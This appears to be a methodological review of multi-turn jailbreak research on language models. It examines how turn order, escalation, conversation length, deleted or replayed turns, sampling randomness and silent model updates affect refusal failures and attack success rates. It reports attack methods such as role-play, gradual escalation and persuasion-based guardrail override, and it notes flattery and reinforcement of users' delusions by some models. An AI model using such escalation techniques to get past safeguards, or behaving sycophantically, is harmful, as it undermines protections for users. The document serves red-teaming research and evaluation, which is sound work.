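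The opening may matter more than the gradual escalation. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured activations along the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B. The value was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third, so about 94% of the drop came at the first turn. But unlike the plain request, the first turn also used softer wording and introduced the role, so the measurement can't separate the effect of a good opening from the effects of wording and framing.

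### Cases where shuffling changes little

Order made little difference in a test of *many-shot jailbreaking*, which puts a long list of invented questions and harmful answers into a single message before the real request. The test shows how a model reacts to a long record of apparent compliance, though this isn't a multi-turn jailbreak in the sense used here. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) collected 30 successful prompts of this kind for models such as Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B and shuffled the examples within each. Most of the prompts still worked, and prompts that had failed before the shuffling still failed.

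They call the experiment preliminary and give no percentages. Still, the way they chose the prompts makes the result a little stronger than it looks. Some prompts that succeed once will fail on a second try by chance, even in the original order, yet most of the chosen prompts succeeded again despite the shuffling.

The result doesn't contradict the Vicuna figures. In a many-shot prompt, each question and answer stands alone, and the examples don't build from mild to severe. If order matters elsewhere because of links between messages or escalation, shuffling should have very little effect here.

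Order also had only a small effect on a defence that reads the conversation as it unfolds. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system with one component that checks the conversation history for escalation. They shuffled the history for that component only, while the model under attack still saw the messages in their original order. Shuffling raised the ASR from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama3-8B. Without any defence, the same attack succeeded 90% and 73% of the time, respectively.

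Ma, Xu and colleagues conclude that the component relies on message order, but the increases are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In their main results, the complete defence had rates of 0.5% and 1.0% against the same attack on the same collection of requests, so two sets of unshuffled figures already differ by 0.2 points. Even if the increases are real, the defence blocked nearly every attack with the history out of order, so it probably relied mostly on the content of the messages or on its other components. The experiment does not show how the attacked models would have responded to a shuffled conversation.

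Outside jailbreaking, the evidence is mixed. In *AMEL* (2026), 12 models from five providers made judgements after a run of mostly positive or mostly negative ones. The earlier judgements pulled the later ones in the same direction, especially where a model was uncertain to begin with. But position within the conversation made no difference, and five skewed turns had the same effect as fifty. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found order effects in how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, and traced them to internal features that differ between models, post-training releases and system prompts. If the same is true of refusals, an order effect that a tester finds in one release may not appear in the next.

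### Is it the order or the coherence?

Shuffling a conversation usually breaks the references between its messages. In the detective novel example, a model that gets the question about "the three" too early might return a clarifying question or a random guess, and a judge would record either as a failed jailbreak. The success rate would fall even if the model were just as likely to reveal the culprit when the references were clear.

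In the most direct shuffling experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scenes of their role-playing conversations without changing the final request, and report that compliance fell substantially. They conclude that compliance depends on the path of the conversation as well as its content. But later scenes in a role-play usually rely on people and situations from earlier ones, so compliance may have fallen because the model no longer understood what the final request referred to.

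This objection applies less to the schedule experiment. Its auxiliary questions came from a labelled collection and were not written as a single dialogue, so there were probably fewer references between them to break. However, the random schedule had the same mix of levels as the rising one but not necessarily the same questions, so any difference in results may reflect content as well as order.

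A test could separate the two explanations by writing every conversation in two versions. In the linked version, messages refer back to earlier ones in the usual way. In the self-contained version, each message names whatever it is about, so it makes sense in any position. The tester then runs both versions in rising and in shuffled order. These invented results show how to read such a test:

| Version | Rising order | Shuffled | Loss from shuffling |
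|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Self-contained | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

Shuffling the self-contained version breaks no references, so its loss of 10 points estimates the effect of order alone. The linked version loses 30 points more, which estimates the effect of broken references. If $L$ and $S$ stand for the success rates of the linked and self-contained versions:

$$\text{order effect} = S_{\text{rising}} - S_{\text{shuffled}}$$

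$$\text{coherence effect} = (L_{\text{rising}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}) - (S_{\text{rising}} - S_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Both versions are necessary because rewriting a message changes more than its references. "Which of the doctor, the niece and the pianist does the detective accuse?" is more explicit than "which of the three", and a model might refuse it more often wherever it appears in the conversation. Comparing each version only with its own shuffled form removes the effect of this difference, at least when the success rates aren't close to 0% or 100%.

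When testers reorder a conversation, they should keep the message just before the final request in place. Otherwise, they can't separate the effect of the overall order from the effect of whichever message came last. They can move each message together with its recorded reply, which shows how the model responds to the same material in a different order. Letting the model write new replies is closer to real use, but an early sensitive message may then draw a refusal that wasn't in the original conversation. Running the test both ways would show how much of an order effect comes from such refusals.

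The test would need more requests than the 50 in the schedule experiment. With 50 different requests in each of the four conditions and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the coherence effect is about 28 percentage points, almost as large as the effect in the invented example. With 200 requests per condition, it falls to about 14 points.

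## How much of the earlier conversation does a failure depend on?

A failure usually depends on only part of the earlier conversation. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) cut the opening messages from successful five-turn jailbreaks and replayed the rest in a new chat. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get an equally harmful reply. That figure may understate how much the earlier turns matter, because a replay that succeeds by chance can make a deleted message look unnecessary. It also doesn't account for what the attacker learned from the deleted turns.

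Li, Wulianghai and colleagues use the terms "accumulation" and "organisation" for two rival explanations of why a conversation succeeds where a single request fails. Accumulation means that the amount of text weakens the safeguards, whatever the text is about. If organisation is right, the earlier turns work because of how they lead up to the request, and the same amount of text without that structure would be much less effective.

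### Does length do the work?

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues put the same forbidden requests to four models in three ways. In the direct version, the attacker sent the request alone. In the persistent version, the attacker repeated it after each refusal with slightly different wording, up to a fixed number of attempts. In the escalating version, the attacker used FITD's series of increasingly sensitive requests.

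| Model | Direct | Persistent | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added only 2 to 6 percentage points to the direct rate, while escalation added 39 to 62. This is good evidence against the simplest accumulation explanation, that any extra turns help.

However, the persistent and escalating conversations differed in content as well as organisation. Every retry in the persistent version followed a refusal, so its history contained openly harmful requests and refusals, while the escalating version's history contained harmless questions and answers. Since a refusal in the history makes later compliance less likely, the refusals may have offset any effect of the extra length. Refusals also tend to be shorter than answers, so two conversations with the same number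 of turns can contain very different amounts of text.

The small gain from persistence on GPT-4o fits this. If three independent attempts each had a 12% chance of success, at least one would succeed 32% of the time, but persistence succeeded only 18% of the time. Some of that shortfall must come from differences between requests, because repeating a request that the model always refuses gains nothing. Earlier refusals in the conversation could explain some of the rest.

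The same team's schedule experiment controls better for length, because repeating mild questions made the conversation longer without escalating it. Repeating them raised the success rate by 22 to 96 points over the starting rate, depending on the model, and on five of the seven models the success rate came within 10 points of the rate under the rising schedule. Most of the gain in that experiment therefore didn't require escalation.

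That still doesn't show that length is the cause. The mild questions came from the same graded collection as the others, and a run of them may affect the model's response in a way that a chat about gardening would not. To isolate length, a tester would have to put the same amount of unrelated, harmless conversation before the request, which neither experiment did.

### Deleting one turn

Another approach is to remove parts of a finished conversation. He et al. removed one earlier message and the model's reply to it. They left the rest of the history unchanged, including the model's other replies, and had the model answer the same final message again. A judge then scored the new answer. The researchers did this for each turn except the last.

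In conversations where the jailbreak had succeeded, 47.1% of the deletions made the new answer safe, and He and colleagues called those deleted turns critical. The answer was still harmful after the other 52.9%, and they called those turns redundant. In conversations where the jailbreak had failed, 94.1% of the deletions made no difference. The other 5.9% led to a harmful answer, so the deleted turn may have been preventing one.

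These labels are less reliable than they look, because the model might have answered differently even with nothing deleted. Let $p$ be the chance that the final message gets a harmful answer with the full history, and $p_{-t}$ the chance after deleting turn $t$. With one new answer per deletion, the test labels a turn in a successful conversation as critical with probability:

$$P(\text{critical}) = 1 - p_{-t}$$

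But the turn's real contribution is $p - p_{-t}$. Three invented cases show how far apart these can be:

| Chance with full history | Chance after deletion | Labelled critical | Real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53% | 47% | 47 points |
| 75% | 53% | 47% | 22 points |
| 53% | 53% | 47% | None |

All three match the published 47%, including the last, where the deleted turn has no effect. To tell them apart, a tester would have to regenerate the final answer several times with the turn and several times without it. The same problem affects conversations where the jailbreak failed. If such a conversation has a 6% chance of succeeding on each try, deleting an irrelevant turn will appear to make the safeguards fail 6% of the time.

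Sampling only one answer after deleting a turn can also make an important turn look redundant. If the deletion lowers the chance of a harmful answer from 90% to 40%, that one answer would still be harmful 40% of the time.

He and colleagues used scores from these deletions to train an attacker model. Its success rate was about 25% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest comparable attacker. This suggests the scores contain some real information, though the training method also changed in other ways.

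Even if every label were correct, "52.9% redundant" wouldn't mean that half of the turns could be deleted together. If two turns establish the same background, the model may need one of them but not both. The "critical" label is also ambiguous, because deleting a turn, like shuffling the turns, can break a reference in the final message and leave the model unable to understand it.

### Replaying only the last messages

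Wei and colleagues removed messages only from the beginning, and they kept none of the model's old replies. They tested the last message on its own in a new chat, then the last two, and so on up to the full sequence, with the model writing a new reply to each message. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of messages that gets back to the original harmfulness score:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \geq v - \epsilon\}$$

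Here $v$ is the original score, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score after replaying the last $k$ messages, and $\epsilon$ is the largest drop that still counts as a match. The ratio of the horizon to the original number of messages is 1 if the replay needs every message.

Wei and colleagues tried this on successful conversations from two automated attackers, X-Teaming against Llama-3.3-70B and a trained attacker called TROJail against Llama-3.1-8B. For conversations of three or more turns, the average ratio was between about 0.5 and 0.6. For two-turn conversations, it was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. A two-turn conversation can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the last message was enough by itself in 54% of the two-turn X-Teaming conversations and 64% of the TROJail ones. The first X-Teaming run produced few successful five-turn conversations, so they ran another with 1,500 harmful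 requests. That run produced 111 successful five-turn conversations, with an average ratio of 0.51, or about 2.6 of the five messages.

Because the method takes the shortest sequence that works, a lucky success at any shorter length lowers the ratio. Suppose that replaying all five messages always works, and that every shorter version works only 35% of the time. With one independent try at each length, the average ratio would be 0.51, the same as the published figure. So the ratio could be about one half even if the early messages nearly triple the success rate. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays could give more robust estimates.

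The ratio also doesn't measure how much the attacker relied on earlier replies to write the later messages. Suppose the detective novel reader learns from one reply that the suspects are the doctor, the niece and the pianist, then asks which of them the detective accuses, naming all three. That final message might get the same answer in a new chat, but the reader needed the earlier reply to write it.

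Wei and colleagues make the same distinction, and one of their training experiments supports it. TROJail's training normally gives every message in a successful conversation the same credit. When they gave no credit to messages before the effective horizon, results improved in five of nine combinations of model and test set but got worse in the other four. Giving those messages a small share of the credit improved results in all nine. This is consistent with early messages helping an attacker find the later ones, but the evidence is indirect.

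### When a shorter history makes failure more likely

Wei and colleagues found that removing old turns made attacks more successful, the opposite of what we would expect if length itself wore safeguards down. They continued failed attacks on six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 2026. Each attack had already used five turns and got up to five more. With X-Teaming as the attacker, continuing from the full history raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 points. Going back to the most promising turn raised it by 10.5 points when they kept everything before that turn, and by 17.4 points when they kept only the messages needed to recover the turn's score.

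The last two conditions restarted from the same point in the search, so the difference between them is some evidence that earlier turns can hinder an attacker. But the comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers had to find the shortened history by replaying the messages at several lengths and keeping a version that scored at least as well as the original. The other conditions didn't get these extra replays, and a lucky replay could have scored higher than the point it was meant to recover.

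Role-playing conversations depend more on their history, though perhaps less than one might expect. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the history from their STAR attack, so that Llama-3-8B received each message as if it were the first. The failure rate fell by 25.5 points. They report 94% for the full method on the same model and requests, so roughly two-thirds of the requests still succeeded. Each message still contained the invented role and the softened wording, which could often be enough without any earlier turns.

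In another test, Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the final request fixed and cut down the scenes before it. Shortening each scene reduced compliance. Keeping only the last two scenes also reduced it, and by more than keeping only the last one. They suggest that a middle scene becomes noise once the opening that explained it is removed. If so, a scene that increases compliance when the opening is present may reduce it when the opening is missing.

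### What happens as a conversation gets longer?

Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, measured how soon failures appear in five-turn conversations. One model played a user who wanted an essay arguing against an established scientific or historical fact, such as the shape of the Earth, and another played the assistant. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 took both roles in every combination, which gave 540 conversations.

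The assistant had written such an essay by the first turn in 6% of conversations, by the second in 22% and by the third in 26%. The last two turns together added only about 2 points. These figures are cumulative and can't fall, so the failure rate among conversations that had not yet failed is more informative. That rate was about 17% at the second turn, 5% at the third, and under 3% over the fourth and fifth combined.

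So the risk per turn did not keep rising, partly because the easiest cases drop out first, leaving topics on which the assistant rarely gives way. The content of the turns also changed. The simulated user had instructions to bring a new argument each time and to recast the essay as a fictional character's opinion if the assistant refused in the first two or three turns. The jump at the second turn could therefore come from a new argument or framing rather than from the extra turn.

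Holocaust denial stayed near 0% throughout, with one essay in 90 conversations, partly because of the simulated users. Qwen3.5-397B, playing the user, declined to ask for the essay in all 29 of the opening messages that Nogueira and colleagues classified, so those conversations hardly tested the assistant, although the only essay came from one of Qwen's conversations. The other two simulated users nearly always asked for the essay, and none of their 60 conversations produced one, so the assistants' resistance on this topic looks real, at least over five turns. Nogueira and colleagues expect that ten or more turns would make little difference, but they didn't test this.

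Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested much longer conversations, with up to 51 replies. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. They report the longest conversations as having a depth of 101 because they count messages from both sides, starting from zero.

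| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th | Safe at 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, 67% to 75% of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply, and the rest happened over the next 45 replies. The figures for the sixth reply come from a separate experiment that explored every branch of short conversations, but Salmani and Lewis report that the two experiments agree where they overlap.

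These percentages measure something different from the essay study's cumulative rates. Salmani and Lewis let each conversation continue after its first unsafe reply, so an unsafe 51st reply could be a new failure or part of one that began with the fourth. A model that starts giving unsafe replies early and never stops would have a low safe rate late in the conversation, even if the later turns did nothing more to weaken its safeguards.

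Salmani and Lewis did find one sign that the earlier conversation matters. The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time, while the assistant's replies continued to get worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. But a harmless-looking follow-up such as "please go on" can still ask for harmful material, and the earlier conversation may also have made the classifier more likely to rate the same reply as unsafe. They say their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length, since the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all change together.

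Persistence seems to have had a much larger effect here than in the comparison on GPT-4o and the other three models. In that comparison the attacker could only repeat the request with minor rewording, whereas this simulated user could change its approach and build on partial answers. The rules for counting failures also differed, because Llama Guard 4 could flag any unsafe reply, even one that didn't fulfill the original request. The thousands of conversations per model covered only two requests, so they give a precise estimate for those two but little evidence of how common such declines are.

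### One message or several?

Putting a whole conversation into a single message removes the turns but keeps the user's words. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, ran an early version of this test on eight models. They disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code and sent the same text either in one message or spread over several. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several.

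Results for individual models differed from those averages. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful prompts worked only when split across several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, 33.3% of the successful prompts worked only as a single message, and none worked only when split. GPT-3.5 often failed to interpret the coded requests correctly, and it interpreted even fewer correctly when they were split across messages.

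Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt once per format, so some prompts would have switched from failure to success on a second try in the same format. The Claude percentages are also consistent with as few as 12 successful prompts, five of which worked only in pieces and one only as a whole. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven among six prompts would still occur about 22% of the time. The model's input also differed between formats, because when the text came in pieces, the model's reply to each piece became part of the history.

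Later evidence is mixed. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took successful conversations from the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset and combined the user's messages from each into one structured prompt. Success rates rose by up to 17.5 percentage points over the original conversations, on models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. This suggests that the back-and-forth was unnecessary once a person had found the right messages.

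However, the comparison favours the single message in at least two ways. Ha and colleagues tried three single-message formats, and their combined score compared the most harmful of the three replies with one reply from the original conversation. They also judged only the last reply of each original conversation, while the single message drew one long reply to all of the user's questions, which gave the judge more text that could contain something harmful.

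*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that multi-turn prompts succeeded more often than single messages, and that the advantage grew as the number of turns increased from two to six. In the five categories of harm with the lowest single-message success rates, moving to six turns raised success by up to 44.8 points. But a different program wrote the single messages, so the content differed. Song and colleagues also built their collection from multi-turn prompts that had already succeeded against several models. Choosing the categories where single messages did worst also makes the gap look larger, since some of those low rates will be partly due to chance.

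None of the three comparisons cleanly isolates the effect of format, but together they are evidence against the claim that a conversation is always more dangerous than the same words in one message. The results of Ha and colleagues are also consistent with the replay experiments, in which the later messages often worked without the earlier exchanges.

### How can order matter if many turns are dispensable?

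A jailbreak that still works after a tester deletes a turn may fail if the tester moves that turn instead. The model never sees a sensitive question that has been deleted from the middle of a conversation, but if the question is moved to the beginning, the model may refuse to answer it, and the refusal then stays in the history.

We can illustrate this with the logistic curve from the discussion of wording, using invented numbers. Suppose the final request alone has a compliance score of −1, each earlier question that the model answers adds 1.5, and a refusal in the history subtracts 3.

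| Earlier conversation | Score | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Three answered questions | 3.5 | 97% |
| One of them deleted | 2 | 88% |
| Two deleted | 0.5 | 62% |
| All three deleted | −1 | 27% |
| One moved to the front and refused, two answered | −1 | 27% |

Together, the three questions raise the chance of compliance from 27% to 97%, but deleting any one of them leaves the attack nearly as successful. Someone who tested the conversation by deleting one turn at a time would therefore usually conclude that all three are redundant. Moving just one of them to a place where the model refuses it cancels the whole gain.

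The replay experiments could not have detected an effect of message order, because Wei and colleagues always kept the remaining messages in their original order, with the same message last. Their results show that a conversation can often start later and still produce the failure, but the failure may still depend on the order of the remaining messages.

Real conversations won't match these numbers, and the effect of a refusal varies between models, as it did between Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Two models could therefore have the same number of dispensable turns and still react very differently when the turns are reordered.

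## Why can the same messages produce a different conversation?

A model can refuse a request in one run and comply with the same request, worded identically, in the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels (refuse, partial or comply) across runs.

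Part of this variation comes from the random selection of words, and part from rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is. In a conversation, a small early difference can change everything that follows. The developer of a hosted model may also have changed the system since the last test.

### Temperature and seeds

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. The *temperature*, $T$, controls how much the draw favours the highest scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is:

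$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens could begin a reply. One starts a refusal and has a score of 2, and the other starts an answer and has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model begins an answer 12% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 2% of the time. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which here always starts a refusal.

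The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same *seed*. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a model's reply is therefore repeatable if the seed, model, input, settings and details of the arithmetic all stay the same. However, that reply is only one of many the model could have given, and it may not be typical. A fixed seed also helps little once the input changes, because the same random numbers then select from different probabilities.

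### How often does a refusal flip?

Larsen's experiment tested requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench collections using four temperatures and five seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The *flip rate* is the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

| Model | All 20 settings | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1 |
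|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

A flip rate of 27% doesn't mean that a second run would change 27% of the results, because one odd label out of 20 is enough for a request to count. With Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single reply matched the most common of the five labels about 90% of the time. (That figure comes from a different judge, and it is slightly flattering because the single reply was one of the five.)

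Many of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Each model's responses were less stable for the requests it complied with more often. This fits the pattern for wording, since rewording most easily changes the result for requests that a model refuses only some of the time. Larsen reports that copyright requests were by far the least stable, with 89% of them getting the same label fewer than 16 times out of 20. The exact figures are doubtful, however, because the unstable requests he reports for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to about 132, more than he reports for any model across the whole collection.

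Some of the flips came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same reply five times at temperature 0, but the judge gave inconsistent labels to nine of these sets of identical replies. The judge therefore caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. If it were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge labelled only one of 643 sets inconsistently.

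All of these were single-turn tests, in which each model got one direct request with no system prompt, earlier conversation or jailbreak. The models refused most of the requests, whereas a multi-turn attack tries to bring a model to the point where it might comply, so flip rates could well be higher there. The experiment didn't measure this, or how stable much larger models are.

### Why temperature 0 still isn't repeatable

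A model can reply differently to the same messages even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw. In Larsen's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to only 73% of the requests at this setting, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 18%.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 plus 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

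Rounding wouldn't make results vary between runs if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order changes. A server usually processes requests from several users together, in a *batch*. The batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums, which changes the order of the additions. Users can't see or control how many other people are sending requests at the same time.

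A language model's calculation gives the same result every time it runs on exactly the same batch of requests. The result looks random to an individual user, who doesn't know what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab argues that, in ordinary use, this apparent randomness isn't caused by the chip's parallel cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

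These tiny differences change the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of the same question at temperature 0. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead.

One different word can then change the rest of the reply. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

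In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they ran requests alone and then again on a shared server. The two versions of a reply often matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference their wording had little in common.

Different wording does not necessarily change the safety result, just as both birthplaces given for Feynman are correct. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B varied its wording on 82% of Larsen's requests, but the label changed on only 9%, including changes that came from the judge.

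Rounding can also affect replies above temperature 0. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities in four models and found that those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. With a fixed seed, a small shift in probability changes the chosen token only if the random number falls near the boundary between two tokens, but there are many chances for this to happen in a reply of several hundred tokens.

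In a long conversation, a server may save work by storing its calculations for the earlier text and processing only the new part. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists this reuse, along with changing batches, as a reason why SGLang, a widely used program for running models, can give different outputs for the same input at temperature 0.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines the effect with each request running alone, which rules out other users' requests as the cause. Reusing stored text changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. A tester who sends a whole recorded history at once may therefore get a slightly different calculation from the original conversation, where the history built up turn by turn.

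### What a repeatable server costs

*Batch-invariant* software always does the sums for a request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

Batch-invariant software is slower. In the lab's test on a smaller model, ordinary software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies, while the batch-invariant version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement. Gond and colleagues measured a server handling 11 requests at once. Its output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when just one of them needed a repeatable reply, because the whole batch had to use the slower method.

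Newer methods reduce this slowdown. LLM-42 generates text in the ordinary way, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size of the calculations, and produced 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant software in the same time. The person running the server still has to choose repeatable replies.

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same reply on different hardware or with a different software version. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. Using 32-bit numbers for storage and calculation, instead of the usual, less precise 16-bit ones, reduced the standard deviation to zero.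 The other models varied less, and none of the tasks involved refusals.

There is no obvious reason why rounding would lead to more refusals or more answers, so it probably adds scatter to an attack success rate (ASR) without shifting it far in one direction. Rounding matters most to someone trying to reproduce a particular conversation.

### How small differences add up over several turns

Suppose a tester has five recorded messages, the last of which is the forbidden request. Each of the first four replies has an 80% chance of staying on the expected path, meaning the next recorded message still makes sense after it. Once a reply leaves the path, the conversation doesn't return. The last request succeeds 50% of the time on the path and 5% of the time off it.

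All four replies stay on the path with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%. The overall chance of success is:

$$0.41 \times 0.5 + 0.59 \times 0.05 \approx 0.234$$

So an attack that works half the time under the right conditions works only 23% of the time when someone resends the messages. If they try five times, the chance that every attempt fails is:

$$(1 - 0.234)^5 \approx 0.26$$

A second tester could therefore repeat the procedure correctly five times and still have a 26% chance of never seeing the failure. The next table shows how much this chance depends on how stable the individual replies are.

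| Chance that each reply stays on the path | All four stay on it | Last request succeeds | Five repeats all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 41% | 23% | 26% |
| 60% | 13% | 11% | 56% |

Published successes are also unrepresentative. In the 80% example, about 87% of the successful conversations stayed on the path throughout, compared with 41% of all conversations. A fixed-history replay of a successful conversation, which regenerates only the last reply, would work about 44% of the time on average, almost twice the rate for resending the messages, even though the model and the user's words are the same.

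In the detective novel conversation, the model would leave the path if it named four guests instead of three. With a forbidden request, it might leave the path by refusing an early message that it usually answers.

In a real conversation, unlike in this example, a reply can leave the path gradually, and a later message may bring the conversation back. The 5% figure also applies only if the last request depends heavily on the earlier messages, but in the replay experiments, the later messages often worked without them. If the last request succeeded 30% of the time off the path, the overall rate would be 38%, and all five repeats would fail only 9% of the time. A tester who adapted to each reply could do better still, but would no longer be sending the same messages.

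### When the system changes between tests

The discussion so far assumes that the model itself stays the same, but a tester usually can't check this with a hosted model. The same model name may refer to different models at different times, and even an unchanged model may get different instructions or run on faulty servers.

Some model names are designed to point to different versions over time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", a GPT-5 model that OpenAI offered to developers. According to OpenAI's documentation, which they quote, that name points to whichever version of GPT-5 is currently used in ChatGPT. They compared a test from August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release, with their own test from October. Both used the same 14 opening messages, each followed by a long conversation with a simulated user who was drifting into delusional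 or conspiratorial beliefs.

In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion outnumbered helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help, by roughly ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar ratio. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in the testing procedure caused the reversal. The results show how much a model's behaviour over many turns can change in two months while its name stays the same, although these conversations didn't test jailbreaks.

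A dated version name should be more stable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an apparent exception, but the evidence is weak. The researchers ran a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 eight times in May 2026 and eight more times in June. The score for the effect under study averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. They conclude that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. Eight scores of exactly zero could also mean that part of the measuring software had failed.

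In a small test, chance variation can also look like a model update. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) used Claude through its website, which showed a model name but no fixed version number. Code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed all its tests, and code it wrote the next day failed one. They suggest that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause. But they also saw replies to the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary variation could explain the difference.

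Developers sometimes confirm a hidden change afterwards. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another could make the software drop the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations.

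The routing was also "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably did too. Twenty repeats by one tester could share the same fault, and treating them as 20 independent tests would make the result look more certain than it is. The bugs affected different services at different rates. On Amazon's cloud service, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic gives no figures for refusals, so we can't tell whether the bugs changed the results of safety tests.

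Other changes are deliberate. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that it had become overly flattering. The company reversed the update after a week, according to the timeline in Kirgis and colleagues. Anyone who tested ChatGPT that week used a version that soon disappeared. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, OpenAI had to bring the older model back for paying users who missed it. Once a developer retires a model for good, outsiders can't repeat a test on it unless they have a copy of the model's files.

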